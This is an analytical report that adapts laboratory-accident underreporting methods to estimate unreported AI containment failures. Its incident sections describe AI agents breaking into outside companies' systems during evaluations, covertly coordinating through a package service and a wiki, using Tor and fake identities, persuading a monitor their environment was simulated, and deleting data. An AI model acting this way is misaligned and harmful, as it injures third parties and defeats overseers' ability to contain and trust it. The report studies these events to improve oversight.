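# Estimating unreported AI containment failures from laboratory incident data

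## How laboratory accidents and AI escapes drop out of the count

A containment failure is an event in which a pathogen or an AI system gets past the boundary its operators meant to enforce, whether something broke the boundary or someone had left it open. Laboratories have a long record of such events. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, dates the first published review of laboratory accidents to 1915. The AI record is far shorter. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, each published an account of models that had reached external computer systems during tests. The public record in both fields almost certainly leaves out most incidents, so the missing number has to be estimated from the incidents that surfaced and what is known about how others drop out of the record.

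### What a containment laboratory does

Some work needs live pathogens. Vaccine makers grow viruses in bulk, hospital laboratories culture bacteria from patients to diagnose infections, and researchers infect cells and animals. A containment laboratory lets people do this without exposing themselves or others. Staff handle cultures inside a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. They wear gloves and face protection, and they kill any pathogens in the waste before it leaves the building.

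A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person catches through work in a laboratory. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (2026) lists the usual routes as breathing in the organism, being pricked by a needle or bitten, and being splashed in the eyes or mouth. Most accidents don't cause an infection, so specialists also count exposure incidents, which are events that could have infected someone, whether or not they did. The two counts can differ widely. Canadian law requires licensed laboratories to report exposures, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents, affecting 132 people. One of the 71 was a confirmed infection and two more were suspected infections. The common factors were working with cultures outside the cabinet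 and wearing too little face protection.

A Dutch case shows how containment can fail unnoticed. Since 2020 the Dutch national polio laboratory has tested wastewater from the sites that hold live poliovirus, because infectious virus in the drains means that containment has failed somewhere upstream. It analysed 74 samples in 2022, and one, from 15 November, contained live wild poliovirus. *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2023) describes the investigation that followed. The virus carried two or three mutations that the facility's own stock lacked, which suggested that it had been multiplying inside a person and had not simply gone down a sink. The investigators screened all 51 employees with access to the strain and found one who was shedding it, although this employee was fully vaccinated and had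 no symptoms. Without the sewage test, nobody would have known there was an incident to report.

*Response to a wild poliovirus type 2 (WPV2)-shedding event following accidental exposure* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2017) describes a spill at a Dutch vaccine plant in April 2017. In this case, staff knew about the accident the same day, and monitoring of the two exposed operators detected an infection four days later.

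### What an AI test does

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It can run commands on a computer, read the output and choose its next step, for hours at a stretch and without human involvement. Before releasing a model, developers test what it could do if misused, including how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the model cannot reach systems outside it. The developer usually keeps a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did during one run.

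Developers often run these exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure what the underlying model can do. Containment then depends mostly on the sandbox.

In one set of exercises an outside partner built for Anthropic, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. One invented target company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model broke into the real company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this case and two others. Anthropic found them only by going back through 141,006 runs, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

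An evaluation escape is an AI containment failure that happens while a model is being tested. The word "escape" suggests that the model broke out, which is sometimes accurate. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In the Anthropic case, the environment had been left open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) uses "sandbox escape" only when a model exploits a flaw, not when a boundary is misconfigured. A broader sense that includes both is better suited to a count of containment failures, because the Dutch polio worker would be counted however the virus got out.

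### From event to public record

An incident enters a public count only if someone notices something, someone recognises what it was, someone reports it, and the report becomes public. Occupational health researchers have long worked with such sequences. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, call the obstacles "filters". On their account, an injury on an American shop floor reaches the national statistics only if the worker perceives it, connects it with the job and tells a supervisor. The supervisor then has to accept the complaint as genuine and log it, and the government's survey has to sample that log.

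Whether anyone notices an incident depends heavily on who is looking and how. A spill is much easier to notice than an infection without symptoms. In an AI test, the evidence may be a few lines in a very long transcript. Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its July review.

People tend to forget that noticing a problem and recognizing what it is are separate steps. In 1973 a technician who had been visiting a pox laboratory in London fell ill and went into hospital. She was visibly sick, but before anyone diagnosed smallpox, two people visiting a patient in the next bed had caught it from her, and both died, as Ross and Harper recount. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and on-call staff decided that the test did not need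 to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert does not show that the staff understood what was happening, and how much they had understood by then is hard to judge from outside.

Reporting depends on insiders. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where employees raise incidents on an internal chat platform and other staff decide how intensively to investigate. Ross and Harper note that a biology laboratory may be required to record an accident in its own ledger but never report it nationally.

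Manheim and Lewis (2022) observe that many pathogen exposure incidents are reported to the authorities but never become public. Their paper, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, compiles 71 incidents from news stories, books, official documents and journals. An earlier review confined to the medical literature had found only three of these. An estimate of unreported incidents therefore needs to specify where an incident must appear to count as reported.

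### The formula

Let N be the true number of incidents and n the number in the record. The detection share d is the fraction of all incidents that anyone notices. The recognition share r is the fraction of noticed incidents that someone understands to be containment failures. The reporting share p is the fraction of recognised incidents that reach the record in question. Then

n = N × d × r × p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of laboratories has 100 incidents in a year.

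| Stage | Incidents left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | 100 | |
| Noticed | 50 | d = 50/100 = 0.5 |
| Recognised | 40 | r = 40/50 = 0.8 |
| Reported | 24 | p = 24/40 = 0.6 |

The three shares multiply to 0.24. Dividing 1 by 0.24 gives a multiplier of about 4.2, which converts a reported count into an estimate of the true count. Anyone who knows the shares can work back from the 24 reports to the original 100.

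Each share takes its denominator from the line above. A survey that finds workers reported 60 per cent of the accidents they recognised measures p. A study that compares official reports with every infection a blood test can find measures the whole product, so multiplying its result by d and r would count the same losses twice.

The formula has no separate term for publication because p includes it. If the 24 reports go to a regulator that publishes six, p is 0.6 for the regulator's files and 6/40, or 0.15, for the public record. Using the public record raises the multiplier from 4.2 to about 16.7, although the number of accidents is the same.

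Epidemiologists already use this arithmetic to correct disease statistics. They picture the losses as a pyramid, with every infection in the community at the base and the officially notified cases at the tip. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90 per cent of infections cause symptoms, 60 per cent of people with symptoms seek care, and the notification system captures 55 per cent of those who do. Inverting these figures gives factors of 1.1, 1.7 and 1.8, which multiply to about 3.4 infections for every reported case. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* applies the same rule at each level, using a factor of 1/x, where x is the probability of passing to the next level up.

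Gibbons and colleagues say that a multiplier fits only the kind of record it came from, so a factor derived from notification data should not be applied to laboratory data. They also found that the factors for two common gut infections varied between countries, and even within them.

Filters also stop incidents selectively. Azaroff and colleagues, citing the Australian researchers who devised the filter model, note that the injuries visible at each successive level are fewer and more severe. Suppose the invented 100 incidents consist of 20 serious and 80 minor ones, and that 16 of the serious and 8 of the minor reach the record. The total is still 24 and the overall multiplier still 4.2, but the multiplier is 1.25 for serious incidents and 10 for minor ones. Someone reading the record would conclude that two thirds of all incidents are serious, when the true figure is one fifth. A multiplier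 calculated from one mix of incidents can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Errors in the three shares also compound, so overstating each by 20 per cent makes the estimate of N about 42 per cent too low. The equation is exact only when the shares describe the same incidents that are being counted. If the shares come from other incidents, it holds on average at best, and when n is small, chance can change the estimate considerably. If no incidents are recorded, the estimate is zero whatever the multiplier.

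### Why laboratories are a candidate source

For AI, there are several candidates for n but very little evidence for working out the shares. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts the public AI Incident Database at 1,460 incidents and a similar monitor run by the OECD at 9,218. Both collect alleged harms from AI systems of every kind, so incidents in test environments can account for only part of either count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is closer to the subject because it catalogues failures of AI agents, but it states that none of its counts estimates how often incidents occur. The registry samples what people disclose, and disclosure varies with who is in the habit of publishing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI also lacks a widely adopted system for recording near misses.

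Biologists have looked for the missing cases directly. Some of the older surveys asked laboratory staff about accidents that had never been published, and programmes like the Dutch one look for infections that nobody has reported. Many other industries have studied underreporting too, but laboratories are a useful comparison because they deliberately keep something hazardous on the premises, as an AI developer does when it sets a capable model to work on a hacking exercise, and because outsiders mostly learn of an accident only if an insider tells them.

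A failure in either field may also do no visible harm. The polio worker, for example, felt well. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model on a test task sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

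Laboratory accidents and AI escapes are only partly comparable, since a virus leaves antibodies in the blood while a model leaves a transcript. There is no reason to expect d, r and p to carry over equally well from one to the other, which leaves the question of which of the three laboratory data can supply.

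## Deciding what counts as one containment failure

The formula starts from n, the number of incidents in the record. Before counting, an analyst has to decide how serious an event must be to qualify, where one incident ends and the next begins, and what to divide the total by. Published AI figures range from four incidents to tens of thousands, and much of that gap comes from analysts making these choices differently, often without saying so.

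### How far the event went

Laboratories keep separate counts of exposure incidents, confirmed infections, and infections that a worker passes on to others. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these as the number of accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) analyses reports of 322 exposure incidents. These included nine confirmed infections, none of which a worker passed on to others.

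Infection, the most serious level, is sometimes discovered first. In five of the nine infections, nobody recognised the exposure when it happened, and investigators had to work backwards from the date of the illness to look for it.

A scale for AI can follow the same idea.

| Level | What happened | Nearest laboratory event |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The model tried to get past the boundary and failed | A near miss |
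| Boundary crossed | The model got past the boundary but reached nobody else's systems | Exposure incident |
| Outside system reached | The model connected to someone else's machine that was meant to be off limits | Infection of a worker |
| Outside party harmed | The model broke into such a machine, took or changed data, or caused other damage | Infection in the community |

The laboratory and AI levels match only loosely. An infected worker is still part of the laboratory, but a website that a model reaches belongs to a third party. The first row has only a rough laboratory counterpart because pathogens don't attempt anything. Each event is classified by the highest level it reached, even if it skipped lower ones. For example, a model with an open connection can reach an outside website without trying to get out.

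The count needs a rule for when reaching a system becomes harming its owner. Loading a public web page counts only as reaching a system. Getting into a company's database with a weak password should count as harm even if the model breaks nothing, because the company now has to find out what the model saw and change its credentials. Serious events are more likely to come to light than minor ones, so each level of severity needs its own multiplier where the data allow it.

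### Whether an open connection counts

In July 2026 Anthropic judged its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. It said that its models had gone through "an open path" and that none had deliberately tried to escape. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) went further and denied that the industry's pattern was one of frontier models escaping. It placed the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one outside partner had built all four faulty tests.

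The opposite answer starts from the operator's intent. Anthropic had meant its models to stay offline, but they ended up inside real companies' systems. It makes little difference to those companies whether the model bypassed a security control or used access that had been left open.

Another reason to include these cases is that judgements about a model's motives can change. Anthropic revised its July view in September, after its researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts, altered the evidence the models saw and checked whether they acted differently. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic conceded that it should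 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. A count restricted to misaligned models would have excluded these incidents in July but might have included them in September.

So a count should include incidents involving open connections and record the cause of each incident separately. Forecasts of how often models will escape a sound sandbox should then use only the cases in which a model exploited a flaw, while estimates of how often AI tests affect third parties need both kinds. The Next Web's argument is a good account of the cause but a weak reason to exclude these incidents.

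A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to classify. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. It seems better to count this case by defining "boundary" as any limit the operator intended on which systems the model may act upon, whether or not software enforces it. The lack of a network barrier is a fair argument for leaving the case out, but under that rule an operator could reduce its count of containment failures to zero by giving its models internet access.

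This has a drawback, because operators often don't write down the intended scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

### One incident or many

The four incidents that Anthropic has described show how far the choice of unit can move a total.

| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Evaluation partners that built the faulty tests | 1 |
| Incidents, as Anthropic groups them | 4 |
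| Runs in which a model got into outside systems | 7 |
| Machines that installed one model's malicious software package | 15 |
| Targets that one model scanned while looking for a way in | about 9,000 |

Anthropic groups runs by test and target, so it counts four runs that attacked the same company as one incident. Each of its runs involved a single agent. In contrast, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, describes hundreds of agents using a message board to coordinate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Grouping by main victim would make that breach one incident, while counting each agent separately would make it hundreds of containment failures.

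Laboratory figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. The 322 Canadian exposure incidents exposed 668 people, because one accident can expose everyone in the room. The nine infections therefore amount to 1.3 per cent of the people exposed or 2.8 per cent of the incidents.

The unit also changes the multiplier, which is easier to overlook. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff have a one in ten chance of noticing any single run in which a model gets out. For runs, the detection share is 0.1 and the multiplier, if nothing else goes missing, is 10. Now suppose that each faulty test produces four such runs. If the chances are independent, staff notice at least one of the four with probability

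1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

and the multiplier for faulty tests is about 2.9. Somebody who took the multiplier for runs and applied it to a count of faulty tests would overestimate the true number more than threefold. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, since whatever hides one run from staff probably hides the next one too. That pushes the multiplier for tests back up towards 10.

The most workable unit is the gap in the boundary. All runs in which models get through the same gap in the same test count as one incident until the operator closes the gap. Laboratories likewise count one accident as one incident however many people it exposes, and Anthropic's own grouping is close to this. However, a gap open for a year counts the same as one open for an hour, so a record should also give the number of runs and outside parties for each incident.

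### Incidents per what

A failure rate depends on which runs are included in the denominator. In its July search, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, and found six in which a model broke into outside systems, or one in about 23,500. In the later search, it examined roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs, or one in about 69 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold, although no model had become safer, because Anthropic deliberately widened the second search to include training environments, logs from subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking.

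*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains why bare counts mislead in the same way. A rising number of incidents may mean that people report more readily, that they use AI more, or that a given amount of use causes harm more often. The paper therefore puts the question in a fixed form: how many events of a given kind occur per year among given subjects with a given opportunity for harm?

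For containment failures there are at least four candidates for the subjects.

Runs are the easiest to count, but they vary greatly in length. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a test in which a model answers one question may also count as a run. Agent-hours would correct for length, but an hour in a well-sealed sandbox carries less risk than an hour in a leaky one. Environments are the natural unit for measuring how often operators leave a gap, because every run in an environment shares its gaps. Organisations suit a survey, but counting them gives a start-up with a hundred runs the same weight as a developer with millions.

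Laboratory statistics tend to report incidents per licence or per worker. A licence is roughly comparable to an organisation or a site, but a worker has no good AI equivalent. A technician stays for years and gains experience, whereas a developer can start hundreds of agents for one task and shut them down the same evening. A rate per thousand laboratory workers therefore can't be converted into a rate per thousand agents.

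The multiplier doesn't require that conversion, because the detection, recognition and reporting shares are all fractions of incidents. The number of workers or runs matters for comparing how dangerous two activities are, and for projecting from searched runs to unsearched ones.

### Two figures that are not counts of escapes

On 26 September 2026 Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The sources were describing any step by a frontier model that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, which included sandbox escapes but also getting round guardrails, creating message boards, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. The total included both failed and successful attempts, and some incidents came from exercises in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most had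 caused no known harm outside the companies.

The figure therefore includes behaviour at every level of the scale as well as behaviour outside it. Its unit isn't stated either, so a swarm of agents might count as one incident or hundreds. The figure does suggest that the companies have far more material to sort through than they have published, but how much of it would count as containment failures is unknown.

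The other figure looks more precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, sets out the model's test results. According to Mills, it reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. These were adversarial experiments with tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions that the company had broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks.

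The 1.5 per cent figure is a conditional rate. It estimates how often this model tries to escape the sandbox when it cannot finish the task any other way. It counts all attempts, successful or not, as a share of only those runs that Anthropic designed to create that situation. Applying the rate to the 141,006 runs of the July search would predict about 2,100 escape attempts, but that number would mean very little because an ordinary exercise is supposed to have a solution inside the sandbox.

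Results from contrived tests also vary widely with the model and the scenario. When Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. In internal use of Claude Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic put the combined rate of attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and attempts to access services illegitimately below 0.01 per cent. These figures measure different behaviour in different models, so they are of little use for judging which model is safer. They still give reason not to multiply a rate from one setting by the number of runs in another.

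### What the public databases count

Public AI incident databases mostly define incidents by harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the definition used by the OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs one of the two large incident monitors. Under this definition, an event counts as an AI incident if an AI system injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment, even if it does so only indirectly. The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" a hazard.

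Under these definitions, a model that leaves its sandbox and touches nothing is a hazard at most. A break-in at a company probably qualifies as an incident, though it is debatable whether copying data counts as harm to property. The headline number in the OECD monitor's monthly series combines incidents and hazards.

The AI Incident Database records both harms and near harms as incidents, and what one entry covers varies more. *A pragmatic classification framework* searched it for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Twelve entries for 2025 matched, and the paper's software estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, at least 800 times the number of entries. Most of the entries described a single person or a safety test, but a few summarised a whole problem, in one case through a company's statement about its users.

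Neither database is a good source for the cause of an escape. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Without the transcript, an outsider often can't tell whether a model exploited a flaw or used a connection that someone had left open.

### The definition for the estimate

One containment failure includes every run in which AI agents get past the same intended limit through the same gap in the same test or deployment, until the operator closes that gap. An event counts, whatever its cause, if it reaches "boundary crossed" or higher. Failed attempts don't count, because the boundary held, but they are worth recording as near misses. Each failure counts toward the year it happened, even if the operator discovers it later.

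For evaluation escapes, the question is how many containment failures occur per year among AI tests whose operators meant to limit what the model could act on. By this count, Anthropic's seven runs make four incidents, the nine runs at the UK institute make one, and the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face also make one.

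## The AI escapes on record and how each was found

The records of nine AI containment failures from 2026 include enough dates to trace each one from the event to its publication. The table lists them in the order they happened, with a dash for each missing date.

| Containment failure | Happened | Discovered | Found by | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Search of old transcripts | By 9 September | 9 September |
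| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model (three failures) | April onwards | 24 July | Search of old transcripts | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| OpenAI: agents' first route to the internet | From 26 May | Around 26 May | An internal team | – | In a later technical report |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | – | Unclear | About three months later | 24 September |
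| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Search of old test logs | October | 9 October |
| UK AI Security Institute: hacking exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | Security monitoring | Before 4 August | 4 August |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached the open internet about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and people at the company saw some of it happen. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the breach starts on 20 April, when an agent left a stray file on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not finish its task offline and tried unsuccessfully to get online through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing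 file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and soon they were using the service as a message board.

By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The team therefore noticed the first containment failure almost immediately, but agents continued to use the package service to reach outside systems in June.

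On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, and worked out that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Press accounts had left open how much the staff understood at this point, but they had a fairly accurate picture of what the agents were doing. They apparently did not see that it amounted to a containment failure, so in the formula this was a failure of recognition rather than detection.

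Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and took it down. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant, although the people who handled the June alert had identified it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

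Because OpenAI had closed the earlier route, what followed counts as a separate failure under the rule that one gap makes one incident. (A strict reader could split it further, since the agents found several more flaws along the way.)

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nobody then had reason to connect with Hugging Face.

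The connection became clear on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its intruder. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

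The table credits Hugging Face with the discovery because it knew about the intrusion at least three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI's tool had detected a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that played no part in the break-in. If the agents had not attacked that infrastructure, OpenAI might have learned that its own agents were the intruders only when Hugging Face followed up the server name.

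OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. It explains that behaviour like this does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take people from several specialist teams. The company is now drafting rules for which behaviour staff must escalate.

The earlier failure, which ran from May to July, became public through the investigation of the later one. Without the break-in, few people outside OpenAI would probably have heard of it. The type of model involved makes this even more likely. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI described the pre-release model in the break-in as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Developers usually report a model's behaviour in tests when they release it, so they have no obvious place to report an incident with a model they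 never release. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July, two days later. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, after finding suspicious transcripts. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it searched. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and tried to contact the affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months.

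PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, had detected part of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but nobody learned that an AI test was the source. PyPI removes harmful packages regardless of who uploaded them, so a removal alone doesn't indicate that a model has escaped a test.

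Anthropic had not been reading most of these transcripts. It explained on 31 August that it watched some high-risk evaluations live and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the rest afterwards. A sample can easily miss six runs in 141,006.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had too many transcripts to review by hand in time, so it used AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the July review never examined them. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

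Anthropic then ran a much larger, two-stage search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

That wording doesn't rule out milder cases, and the company published several a month later. At least one of them, the false police tip of 18 July, happened well before the large search, but it isn't clear whether its transcript was among the 481 million. Either way, the result is good evidence that Anthropic had few other equally serious break-ins, but much weaker evidence about events lower on the scale.

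Anthropic separately tested whether its new monitors would have caught the known incidents, and the results give a reason to be cautious about using AI to review AI. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated. The two-stage search did find that case, but a similar one with less visible damage might be harder to catch.

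In a smaller check, Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Within its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find "various" misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Under the definition used here, at least some of these probably count as containment failures at the "boundary crossed" level. The table omits them because Anthropic gave no count, but they may well outnumber the four incidents it described in detail.

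The first accounts of the incidents also needed corrections beyond their interpretation of the models' motives. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it added that the model had deleted records. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured in July that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when researchers reran that model from points along the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic attributes the limits of its first analysis to wanting to disclose quickly, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. It therefore makes sense to take dates of discovery from the first account and severity from the latest when compiling a record.

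METR's investigation could find more escapes. The September agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and can be extended. METR and the research group Redwood Research also examined how the models behaved in the Hugging Face case.

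### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident while the test was still running. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation team began checking the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents' unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, about three days earlier.

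Over the following days AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which covered seven models, using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account on 4 August.

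The speed of detection was impressive but partly due to luck. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security tools reacted because one agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. The test allowed internet access, so an agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection would have been much harder to spot. AISI has since begun auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

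People outside the institute had also seen parts of this incident. The software project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in an isolated environment. But because the agent used fake identities, they had little chance of working out that a government test was responsible.

In October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further study of why the models behaved this way. AISI (2026) maintained that the incident caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic wrote that the models' actions had "impacted real people and organizations". The two statements are compatible because AISI had already acknowledged some limited effects. The case probably belongs at "outside system reached" on the scale set out earlier, since the most serious attempts failed.

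OpenAI has also published an account of incidents during hacking evaluations that other outside testers ran on its models. In one, a misconfigured environment let the models reach the public internet, the same basic fault as in Anthropic's four cases.

The run of incidents is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful new products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether it was. In the largest case, the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. In the British case, a government body with no model to sell disclosed the incident.

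### OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI's problems extended well beyond Hugging Face. On 28 July the company said it was reviewing "broader activity" by its models. That week CTech, an Israeli technology news site, carried a Reuters report that the wider review had found more containment failures. The public learned about further cases only in September, some of them from sources other than OpenAI.

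On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. On 16 September, the company disclosed six more incidents and announced a new process for employees to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

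On 24 September the news again came from outside researchers, who had found signs of undisclosed activity by OpenAI's agents against Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, adds that some agents might still have been active in the weeks before the article, possibly against a cryptocurrency exchange. If so, the measures OpenAI took in July did not fully contain its agents.

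Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises the *New York Times* report on the same cases, which OpenAI confirmed.

| Date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico digital library | Attempt, apparently failed |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public data site | Attempt, apparently failed |
| 18 June | Australia's Medicare statistics service | Agents got in and saw some non-public files |
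| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Attempt; officials say agents obtained no private information |

Only the Medicare case is clearly a containment failure under the definition used here. The others look like near misses, although the last might need more detail to be sure. Australian authorities have found no sign that agents reached patient records. They have opened a forensic investigation and criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to tell them.

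It is unclear who discovered the Medicare intrusion. Outside researchers helped make it public, but the complaint about late notice implies that OpenAI had contacted the Australians, so the company may already have found the case in its own review.

The agents in these four cases were gathering data for ordinary research tasks and looked for another way in when a site blocked them. Nobody had asked them to hack anything. Anthropic's July review covered only hacking evaluations, so the same search at OpenAI would have missed all four cases. They also may not strictly be evaluation escapes, because agents do this kind of work in training as well as in tests.

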